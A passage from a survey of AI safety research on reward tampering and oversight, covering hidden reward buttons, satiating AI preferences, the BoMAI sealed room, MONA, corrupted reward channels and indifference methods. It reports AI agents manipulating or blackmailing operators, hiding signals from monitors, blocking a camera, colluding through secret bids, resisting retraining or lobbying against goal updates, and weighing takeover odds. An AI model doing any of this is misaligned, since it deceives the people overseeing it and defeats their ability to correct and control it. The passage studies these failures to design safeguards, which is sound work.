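Another of Byrnes's modifications is to hide the button. Sometimes, right after the agent sends an email, the operators pause the agent, read the email, score it, and restart the agent with the reward already on its way. The agent sees no hand moving towards a button and no disapproving face, so credit assignment can link the reward only to the email. Ideally, sending a good email would come to feel satisfying in itself, like swallowing food when hungry.

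Hiding the button from the agent makes it much less useful. If the agent knows about the button and wants it pressed, an operator can offer a press in exchange for a job the agent has never done before, such as earning $1 billion. With a hidden button, the operator has to reward the new kind of work until the agent likes doing it. Byrnes doesn't think the hidden version is safe either. He expects the agent to learn to value seeming to do well, and then to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

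### Feeding the agent first

Byrnes and Bostrom both make the agent earn what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, proposes giving the agent most of it without making the agent earn it. Under this proposal, if an AI wants something that costs its developers almost nothing, they should supply it as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

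An AI that wants high scores can be very easy to satisfy, because developers can simply assign the score. If the AI wants the score to change its network, as in training, they can compute that change on a copy and never use the copy. An AI is much harder to satisfy if it wants to influence the model its developers deploy, or if it wants scores only as a means to lasting power.

Mallen compares the AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes a dog more obedient when the trainer can see the dog and controls all the food. If the dog is out of sight, or has found a spilled bag of biscuits, hunger makes it less helpful. The $1 billion job is like training the dog in plain sight, because the operator can check the bank account. Safety research is more like sending the dog out of sight, because an AI that wants a good score may get one with work that only looks good. If the AI already has the score, wanting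 it competes less with any wish the AI has to be helpful.

Mallen suggests finding the right payment by experiment. The developers give the AI a real task and let it choose between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a gamble. The gamble offers a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing the AI wants most and a 1 percent chance of some neutral outcome. The developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. During normal use, they pay that amount for every task unless they catch the AI misbehaving.

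An AI whose wishes are all easy to satisfy should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will deliver the promised reward. If it is 90 percent confident that they will, it needs about an 89 percent chance of success. This calculation is close to Bostrom's and fails in similar cases, such as when the AI is very powerful or doesn't believe the offer.

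The proposal can also fail because the AI has wishes that the rewards don't satisfy. In Mallen's example, 90 percent of an AI's wishes are easy to satisfy and 10 percent are ambitious and harmful. Once the developers have satisfied the easy ones, nearly all of its remaining motivation is harmful, though it still has a reward to lose if they catch it misbehaving. So the proposal is most attractive when an otherwise helpful AI's main flaw is its wish for reward, and least attractive when that wish keeps something worse in check, but developers may not know which kind of AI they have.

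People who commented on Mallen's drafts disagreed most about whether an AI would work less hard once its desire for reward was satisfied. Some couldn't see why it would, while others thought it almost certainly would. Mallen thinks such an AI is fairly likely to become less useful by default. For example, it might stop after its code fails a test for the tenth time, because it has little reward left to gain. A bit more training might restore the effort, but it could also teach the AI to want more reward, so that the original amount no longer satisfied it.

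There is little evidence so far about what current models would accept. Mallen tried the experiment twice on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a question about the American Revolution. The guaranteed payment was a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer. The model generally denied having preferences of this kind. It chose the donation once, but in that trial Mallen had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the alternative, so the choice revealed very little. In the other trial, it wouldn't treat either option as something it wanted. Mallen has since written about directing a model's tendency to cheat for reward into a single "spillway" motivation, which developers would know about and could satisfy.

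### Is it cruel?

Byrnes thinks it would probably be mean to motivate an AI with a reward button, because this looks similar to getting a person addicted to a drug and then offering another dose only in return for obedience. He takes the question seriously because he expects brain-like AI to have a fairly clear claim to consciousness and moral consideration.

On reflection, he finds the case less clear-cut. Designers might be able to build an agent that is drawn to the button but, unlike an addict without the drug, doesn't suffer much when nobody presses it. He doesn't know whether this is possible, and he still doesn't like the idea. He adds that the arrangement is too unstable to last, so even if it is a moral tragedy, it will be brief.

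Mallen's proposal avoids part of this problem, since the AI gets most of what it wants without having to earn it, and he lists a possible moral obligation to the AI among the reasons for giving it. But the AI still loses this if its developers catch it resisting their control, which gives an AI with a legitimate complaint about how they treat it a strong reason to keep quiet.

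## The case for a sealed room and a short horizon

Guards, locks and split keys are meant to hold back an agent that would gain by getting past them. Michael Cohen, who argues that an advanced agent would seize its reward channel, has also helped design an agent that should gain nothing by escaping. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes this agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which works in a sealed room and counts only the rewards it gets before the door opens.

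### An episode in the room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. Suppose the operator is a greenhouse keeper who wants advice about brown rings on her tomato leaves, and an episode lasts 60 steps. At each step, BoMAI can only print a short text on a screen, and she then enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its texts to maximise its total reward for the episode, counting every step equally and ignoring later episodes.

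The keeper can leave at any time by pressing a button. This ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 and a blank observation for every remaining step. If she leaves after step 20, BoMAI loses the 40 points it could still have earned. Nothing happens until an operator returns and starts a new episode, which locks the door again.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the keeper does after she leaves the room, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. Money, allies or copies of itself on the internet would come too late to increase those rewards.

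For tasks that are easy to check, a machine could give the reward instead of the operator. In the discussion under his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen suggests a device that reads BoMAI's text as an amino acid sequence, makes the protein and measures how it behaves. He adds that this raises new questions about how well the room is sealed. But no machine can score a research proposal or a philosophical argument, so those tasks need a person. This is why Cohen and colleagues write that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". The operator widens the range of tasks BoMAI can do, but the safety argument depends on the door and the horizon.

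In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses BoMAI's texts to help it learn. The more BoMAI expects to learn from this, the more likely it is to ask for the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. For example, a probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy their bound, and the mentor would then be needed about seven times in the first thousand episodes and 14 times in the first million. Cohen didn't want BoMAI to explore by itself, because a sufficiently curious agent might try killing everyone to check whether that was a "weird cheat code".

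### Building the room

Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build the room. In their design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The computer is inside the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole room. Cohen and colleagues consider this a much smaller occupational hazard than those faced by coal miners or astronauts.

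The hardest leak to prevent is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. The paper suggests damping the vibration and burying whatever remains in random noise, but leaves the engineering unsolved. It also considers whether an operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. This wouldn't work, because a person blocks only about one every few years.

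### The reward in the memory cell

Even a perfectly sealed room doesn't determine what BoMAI believes about its reward. When the keeper enters 0.6, the computer stores 0.6 in a memory cell. In one world model, the reward is the number she enters. In another, it is whatever number the cell holds, even if somebody changes it later. Both models fit all of BoMAI's experience as long as nobody has ever changed a cell. The second is a proximal model, like the one in which reward is whatever the camera records.

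If BoMAI believed the second model, it might try to trick the keeper into starting a process outside the room that eventually changed the cell to 1. The walls can't prevent this, because she would still remember the instructions after she left.

BoMAI plans with a single world model, the one it considers most probable when the episode begins. The designers therefore need the first model to win even though the evidence can't separate the two, and they do this by penalising memory. Each world model is a program that reads BoMAI's actions and prints the observations and rewards it predicts. During an episode, the program can use only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ. Between episodes it has unlimited memory, but it can't print anything. Before BoMAI has any experience, the program's weight is proportional to

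β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at one half, a program that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. (The 2021 version of the design also counts the program's internal states as memory.)

A harmless program can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, and work out what happened there after the episode, when memory is no longer limited. If a program instead makes this episode's rewards depend on what the keeper does after leaving, it must predict the outside world within the limited memory, because it has to output the rewards before the episode ends. If this prediction takes extra memory, the penalty favours the harmless program.

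### The theorem and its assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode have affected. Let μ be a perfectly accurate world model, and let Space(ν) be the memory that a model ν uses during an episode. The *Space Requirements Assumption* is that, for any small enough error ε, the following holds with probability 1:

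if ν is accurate to within ε and is not benign, then Space(ν) > Space(μ)

Accuracy here covers only the consequences of what BoMAI actually does. The model may still be wrong about plans that BoMAI never tries.

The proof combines three facts. With enough experience, the model BoMAI plans with becomes accurate to within ε. If β is small enough, that model very probably ends up using no more memory than μ. And by the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than μ must be benign. The *eventual-benignity theorem* follows:

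P(from some episode i₀ onwards, BoMAI's model is always benign) → 1 as β → 0

The assumption is the weakest part of the argument. A harmful program might slightly simplify its model of the room and use the memory saved for a crude model of the outside world. The assumption implies that this stops working once the program has to predict events in the room almost perfectly. That seems plausible, but Cohen and colleagues don't prove it.

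The theorem is also "asymptotic", meaning it describes what happens in the long run. It doesn't estimate i₀ or give the operators a way to tell when they have reached it. If i₀ were 10,000 and BoMAI ran one episode a day, the guarantee would begin after about 27 years.

This came up in the discussion under Cohen's post, where he offered prizes for good comments. Wei Dai won the largest, $120, for arguing that the most probable world model might be a program that simulates intelligent aliens. The aliens would predict the operator accurately until they saw a chance to manipulate her. A commenter pointed out that the theorem was "consistent with the aliens causing trouble any finite number of times". Cohen later replaced the prior they were discussing, which penalised computing time instead of memory, but the commenter's point applies to any guarantee that starts at an unknown episode.

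For any fixed β, BoMAI also has some chance of never becoming permanently benign. A smaller β reduces this chance but slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 1,000 more memory cells than a crude one. BoMAI then needs about 1,000 bits of evidence to rank the accurate model higher if β is 1/2, and about 10,000 bits if β is 1/1,024.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that BoMAI would be harmless from the start. It should soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this in early episodes. It would probably learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is a good reason for optimism, but it isn't part of the proof. Nobody can test this by running BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives.

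### Does a bigger world need more memory?

To see whether the assumption could be tested, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard problems for reinforcement learning. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest layer, and the environment's size by the number of dimensions in the task's state.

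Environments with more dimensions generally had wider networks. The network had a width of 20 for a car on a hill, which has two dimensions, and 1,600 for the harder of two tasks with a two-legged walker, which has 24. But the pattern is rough. The width was only 8 for a pendulum with three dimensions, and 400 for the easier walker task, which also has 24.

This is weak evidence for the assumption. People who post results on a leaderboard have little reason to look for the smallest network that works, and several of these networks choose actions without predicting what the environment will do. The assumption also compares a model of a room with a model of the same room plus the world outside, whereas environments like the pendulum and the walker aren't nested. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and they suggest testing nested environments next.

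### An operator within reach

BoMAI has a reason to manipulate the person in the room, though it has none to seize power outside. It earns reward when its answer convinces her, even if the answer is wrong in ways she can't detect.

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. If she does, BoMAI should still be expected to say no, because she would otherwise leave for the hospital and end its rewards. In a 60-step episode, telling the truth at step 5 would earn it at most 5 points, while false reassurance could earn up to 60. One suggested fix is to let the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode whenever she likes, so BoMAI gains nothing by keeping her there.

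Cohen and colleagues reply that deception in the room isn't catastrophic, so people can discover it and adjust the setup. If a plan turns out to be faulty, the team now understands the problem better and can ask for another. In the next episode, they can ask BoMAI for the best argument against the new plan. Another version of the setup puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

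In a third version, BoMAI gets no reward. The operator ends each episode by estimating the probability p that some future event will happen, and BoMAI tries to maximise the expected score of that forecast. The score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A 90 percent forecast scores −0.11 if the event happens, while a 50 percent forecast scores −0.69 whether it happens or not. BoMAI therefore does better by improving the operator's understanding than by sounding convincing. It also has no reason to rig the event, because its designers make it predict outcomes as if its texts couldn't affect them.

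Paul Christiano objected that the original design produces "answers that look good to a human" rather than ones that are actually good. People who relied on the design would soon fall behind others whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

Wei Dai also raised a more dangerous possibility, that an operator whom BoMAI had manipulated into giving high rewards might leave the room with a persuasive and harmful idea and spread it. BoMAI wouldn't have intended this, but it would have no reason to prevent it. Cohen answered that surprising outcomes are much less likely when nothing is optimising for them. He compared the worry to the fear that the first nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, which people were right to take seriously.

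Adjusting the setup after each failure could make this problem worse. Suppose one in 20 ways of manipulating an operator would cause lasting harm outside the room. If the designers abandon BoMAI after the first manipulated operator, the risk of such harm is 5 percent. If they instead block each method and try again until they have seen ten different methods, the risk is about 40 percent.

Another commenter argued that the setup is safe because the operator is easy to manipulate, so BoMAI won't bother with anything harder. If operators became harder to fool, the commenter said, it might find a way to tamper with the electronics or the door. Cohen disagreed. He thinks the safety comes entirely from the secure room, and he accepted that the setup is unsafe without one. His case therefore depends on the concrete and lasers stopping an agent that might find them easier to beat than a sceptical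 operator.

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it maximum reward, and its reward wouldn't depend on whether the damage happened. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They add that a threat to destroy the world is probably not the most credible one it could make.

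The first reply works against an open threat, as long as the operator keeps calm. But an operator who does nothing also gives up any useful advice BoMAI gave in that episode. And if BoMAI has hidden something harmful in a plan that looks good, the operator may not know there is anything to avoid.

### A short horizon without a room

BoMAI needs a sealed room because its horizon is a whole episode. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a much shorter horizon, usually a single step, and no room. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

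An agent that cares only about the next reward would be useless for many jobs. The greenhouse robot, for instance, would never refill its tank. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, solves this by having an overseer look ahead on the agent's behalf. An ordinary learner favours actions with a high expected total of present and later rewards, while a MONA learner favours those with a high

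R₁ + A

where R₁ is the next reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

Suppose the robot can refill its tank or wrap the probe in a wet cloth, and the probe takes its next reading an hour later. The keeper scores each action before that reading arrives.

| Action | Reward now | Later reward | Keeper's approval | Value in ordinary training | Value in MONA |
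| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refill the tank | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrap the probe | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Ordinary training teaches the robot to wrap the probe, while MONA teaches it to refill the tank. MONA works here as long as the keeper sees no reason to approve of the cloth, even if she doesn't realise it is a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence its current reward and the overseer's approval, so it could gain by misleading her about what it is doing now.

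### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In each, they used the same rewards and approval scores for MONA and ordinary training. The only difference was whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer". Without that prompt, it was too good at these problems to show much improvement.

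In the second, the same model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. Its summary of a Welsh teacher's finances was favourable, but the tone turned suspicious when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English". Switching nationalities this way across the data sharply reduced the model's performance. It barely affected the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

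The monitor's penalty mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one of the boxes, it can push both into the hole. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 by the honest route and 1.70 by the trick.

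An agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to finish the task but too short for it to block the camera.

The experiment clearly shows tampering that depends on the horizon, but the overseer's job was easy. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. They could also see when the agent blocked the camera, so they knew which horizons were safe. A designer who can't detect tampering would have to choose a horizon without knowing whether it was safe.

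A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes using an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 as a secret signal, but the collusion didn't last, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

### Approval without results

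MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on how the agent's actions turn out. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues changed the loan task. They passed the summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval, instead of judging whether the summary followed the rules. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary.

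Better forecasts can bring the same problem back. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast each summary's reward, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

MONA directly conflicts with Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards, because the overseer's approval is a form of prejudgement. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may miss some good strategies as a result. Their example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

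A MONA agent can still outperform one that only imitates people. If the approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn from the next step onwards, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it while they still could, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They compare ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because it selects for the behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

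### Tricks that fit in one step

A short horizon doesn't prevent a trick that is rewarded immediately. If the greenhouse robot can wrap the probe and get a wet reading within the same hour, MONA reinforces the trick in full. The coding model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. Africa and Ting's agents are an extreme case because they can always tamper.

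Designers can shorten the step until an overseer can judge everything that happens in it. For the robot, this might mean approving each movement of its arm. But a very capable agent might do serious damage in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short the steps would have to be.

MONA also gives a weaker assurance than BoMAI about the agent's aims. BoMAI is defined to maximize reward within the current episode, so it can't aim for anything beyond that episode. MONA trains a neural network without rewarding it for long-term schemes, but the network may already have long-term aims from earlier training and could still pursue them.

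## The case for treating the signal as evidence about the goal

Locks, guards and short horizons are meant to stop an agent from getting reward in the wrong way, but the agent still seeks reward. Some researchers think the mistake is building an agent to maximise the signal at all. Suppose the greenhouse robot's goal is healthy plants, and it treats a press of the keeper's button as evidence about their health. It then gains nothing by pressing the button itself, just as a patient who wants to be well gains nothing by forging her blood test. The robot still has to work out when the evidence is wrong.

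### The robot in the shower

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give this problem a formal setting. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which the agent never sees, and a corruption function Cₛ that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

In most states, the function leaves the reward unchanged. But in one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. The same formula covers both misspecification and deliberate wireheading, because it doesn't depend on why the observed and true rewards differ. Regret is calculated only from the true reward.

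Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose that in one world baking cakes is good and the shower reading is false. In a mirror-image world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes to match, so the robot observes exactly the same rewards. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to one point per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

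The problem becomes much easier if some states are certainly safe, at most q of the others are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can end up in a corrupt state such as the shower. Surprisingly, so can an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. In the worst case, both lose 1 − 1/n points per step, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

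The second agent fails because it cannot check a reading. After exploring, it settles on whichever reading it considers the best sign of a high true reward, and that reading may come from a corrupt state. A robot with good reason to distrust wet sensors could do much better, but it would need a source for that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues conclude that treating reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

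### Asking from another room

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the value of standing in the shower only by doing so, but its sensor fails there. With *decoupled feedback*, it can learn about one state while in another. For example, while in the kitchen, it could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose a house has two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and the robot knows that its sensor fails in at most one of them.

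| Feedback | Observed in the kitchen | Observed in the hall | True values still possible (kitchen, hall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Hall 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, hall 1 | Kitchen 0, hall 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that the sensor had failed in both rooms. More generally, the robot can learn every true reward if it can get feedback about each state from at least one safe state, or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If q is three, feedback from seven states is enough, because at least four of them must be sound and the majority is right. Under these conditions, the regret per step of the agent that treats reward as evidence shrinks to zero.

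Some kinds of feedback meet these conditions more easily than others. A supervisor can evaluate almost any situation once the robot is safely back in the laboratory, and stories about how people live can describe almost anything from anywhere. Watching a person act is less useful, since an action mainly reveals what she thinks of the states she could reach next. (Researchers later tested decoupled approval in simulated worlds where agents could tamper.)

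The theorem doesn't help if the supervisor has the same mistaken view of the shower in every room. It also assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in and can't create new corruption, so it doesn't apply to a robot that can build a delusion box.

If cross-checking is impossible, a quantilizer may still help. In this setting, a quantilizer chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid where four tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. A standard learner observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.009. One quantilizer observed about the same reward, but its true average was 0.77. With only one good tile, the best quantilizer's true average was only 0.38, because it had fewer good options to choose from.

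### Following the arrows

Cross-checking helps an agent that aims to find the truth, but designers also need to know when an agent would have a different aim. Everitt and colleagues study this question with *causal influence diagrams* in the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the reward it maximises, and a circle for anything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

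An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows in the diagram from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Designers can therefore rule out the incentive when there is no such path. A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is or whether it is worth having.

Their main example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and the reward at each step is

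R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

Two floor tiles hold the numbers a and b. Stepping on either tile switches its number between −1 and 1. Another tile represents the user, who sets a to 1 and b to −1 when the agent passes. The numbers start the wrong way round, so rocks earn points. A standard agent sets both numbers to 1 and then collects everything.

In the diagram, the agent's actions can affect its reward through the objects in the goal area, as the designers intended, or through a and b. An agent that influences its reward through a and b is tampering with the reward function.

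In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. Visiting a certain tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent adds four fake diamonds and then heads for the goal area, so the reward function is intact but receives false input.

### Judging the future by today's rule

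Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for the first kind of tampering in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at step t, and Sₜ the state of the world at that step. An ordinary agent choosing an action at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps. Schmidhuber's agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores every possible future it considers by the reward function in force at step k.

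Suppose the greenhouse robot's current rule gives one point for each healthy plant, and the robot considers editing the rule to always return 100. Under the current rule, this plan scores no better than leaving the code alone, because the edit wouldn't produce any more healthy plants.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in a similar grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, where the agent could change the reward rule by pushing words around. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. An agent that planned with its current rule didn't push the word. It earned less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds. This design requires an agent that can use its reward function to evaluate outcomes that haven't happened, whereas a standard agent receives only a number after each step.

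Planning with the current rule can create a different problem. An agent that knows people may change the rule, and that it will then act differently, has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid where rocks start out valuable, this agent avoids the user and gathers rocks.

The designers can instead have the agent plan as if it would follow its current rule forever. The possibility of a correction then doesn't affect its plans, so it doesn't avoid the user. The user corrects it on the way, and it gathers diamonds. But for the same reason, it won't protect a good rule from accidental changes.

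The argument assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function's code, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The function also has to score the state of the world, not the function itself. If the agent foresees changes to the function, those changes must carry no useful information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with the function just to see how the user reacts.

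### Rewarding what the agent believes

Keeping today's rule doesn't help with the taped pictures, because it already counts whatever diamonds the agent sees. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. He compares this to caring about his dogs when he can't see or hear them. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and a film of contented dogs wouldn't make him any happier about them.

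The agent first learns a model from its actions and observations. It then looks in the model for something that matches the designers' description, such as a particular person's health, and scores each plan by how the model predicts the plan would affect that thing. An agent with this kind of goal needs accurate information, so it has a reason to avoid a delusion box.

In one of Hibbard's examples, three switches follow a fixed pattern, with a 1 percent chance of a deviation at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns a point for correctly naming the position of the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. If it did, it would miss the deviations as they added up, and after 100 steps it would be right only about two times in three. If the pattern never deviated, an agent that had learned it would neither gain nor lose by overwriting its observations.

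Everitt and colleagues show that this approach can solve the problem of the taped pictures. The agent remembers taping them up, so a good model won't count them as diamonds. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the model stores 90 percent confidence that a plant is healthy as (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If nobody updates the reward function, it will reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist retraining, unless its designers make it ignore such changes when it plans.

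The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it is making progress. Kosoy's instrumental reward functions have a similar limit. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that errors in the model become errors in the utility function. If the greenhouse robot's model doesn't distinguish healthy leaves from green ones, the robot may paint the leaves and believe it has succeeded.

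### The robot with the wristbands

Sometimes designers want the reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to cause it. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert. Later it serves drinks, earning a point for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and losing a point for each one it gives to someone without.

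Half the guests are adults, and the robot can guess a guest's age correctly from looks two-thirds of the time. It can ask for ID, but it loses a point each time. A human checks the ID of 1 percent of the guests the robot hasn't checked, corrects any mistake and deducts a point for it. The robot gives everyone a wristband, because giving a young-looking guest a wristband and then a drink earns about 0.99 points on average, while refusing both earns nothing.

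The solution is to make the reward for drinks depend on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID, which it never actually has to do. That depends on the guest's age, which the robot can't change. A young-looking guest has a one-in-three chance of being an adult, so serving them is now worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 of a point, and the robot refuses.

But this reward depends on an imaginary check, so people can't use a real event to control the robot. In another version, the robot earns or loses points for drinks only when a human has checked the guest's ID. The robot again serves only guests it believes are adults.

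Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that these methods work even if nobody fully understands the reward being modified, and that the agent stays indifferent however capable it becomes. The methods assume that the agent's model of the world is correct. If it isn't, the designers have to calculate the modified reward with the agent's own model.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version of indifference for an off switch. When the agent reaches a state where people can switch it off, it expects the same reward whether they do so or not. But it may still expect more reward from avoiding that state. In one example, it allows the shutdown only because the detour would slightly reduce its reward. An alternative is to give the agent the reward it would have expected from avoiding shutdown.

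### A terminal for changing the goal

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, uses indifference to let people keep changing an agent's goal. Authorised people can upload a new reward function, the *payload*, at an input terminal. The agent maximises a fixed *container* function, which gives it whatever reward the current payload assigns. When people replace payload p with payload i, the container adds a one-off balancing term:

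V(p) − V(i)

V(p) is the total the agent could expect under the old payload if it ignored the terminal from then on, and V(i) is the corresponding total under the new payload.

In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars at each step. A petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1 point. After six steps, people change the value of a petrol car to −2. Ignoring discounting, the agent could have earned 380 points from petrol cars in the remaining 19 steps but can now earn only 190 from electric ones, so the balancing term makes up the difference of 190 points.

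Without the balancing term, the agent has a reason to lobby against the change. It can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare resources to delay the update. Each round of lobbying loses it 2 points and each full step of delay gains it 10, so lobbying raises its score if it takes fewer than five rounds to delay the update by one step. In Holtman's simulations, an agent with enough lobbying power prevented the update permanently. With the balancing term, the agent never lobbied at any level of power that Holtman tried.

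The balancing term worked less well in a more complicated version of the factory. If the agent kept building petrol cars after the update, people would conclude that something was broken and wreck the petrol machinery. This wouldn't happen in practice, because the agent would switch to electric cars. But the balancing term depends on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update, and the attack reduces what it earns there. The compensation was then too small, so the agent lobbied when its power was moderate. When it was more powerful, it didn't lobby, because it could delay the attack in the imagined future instead.

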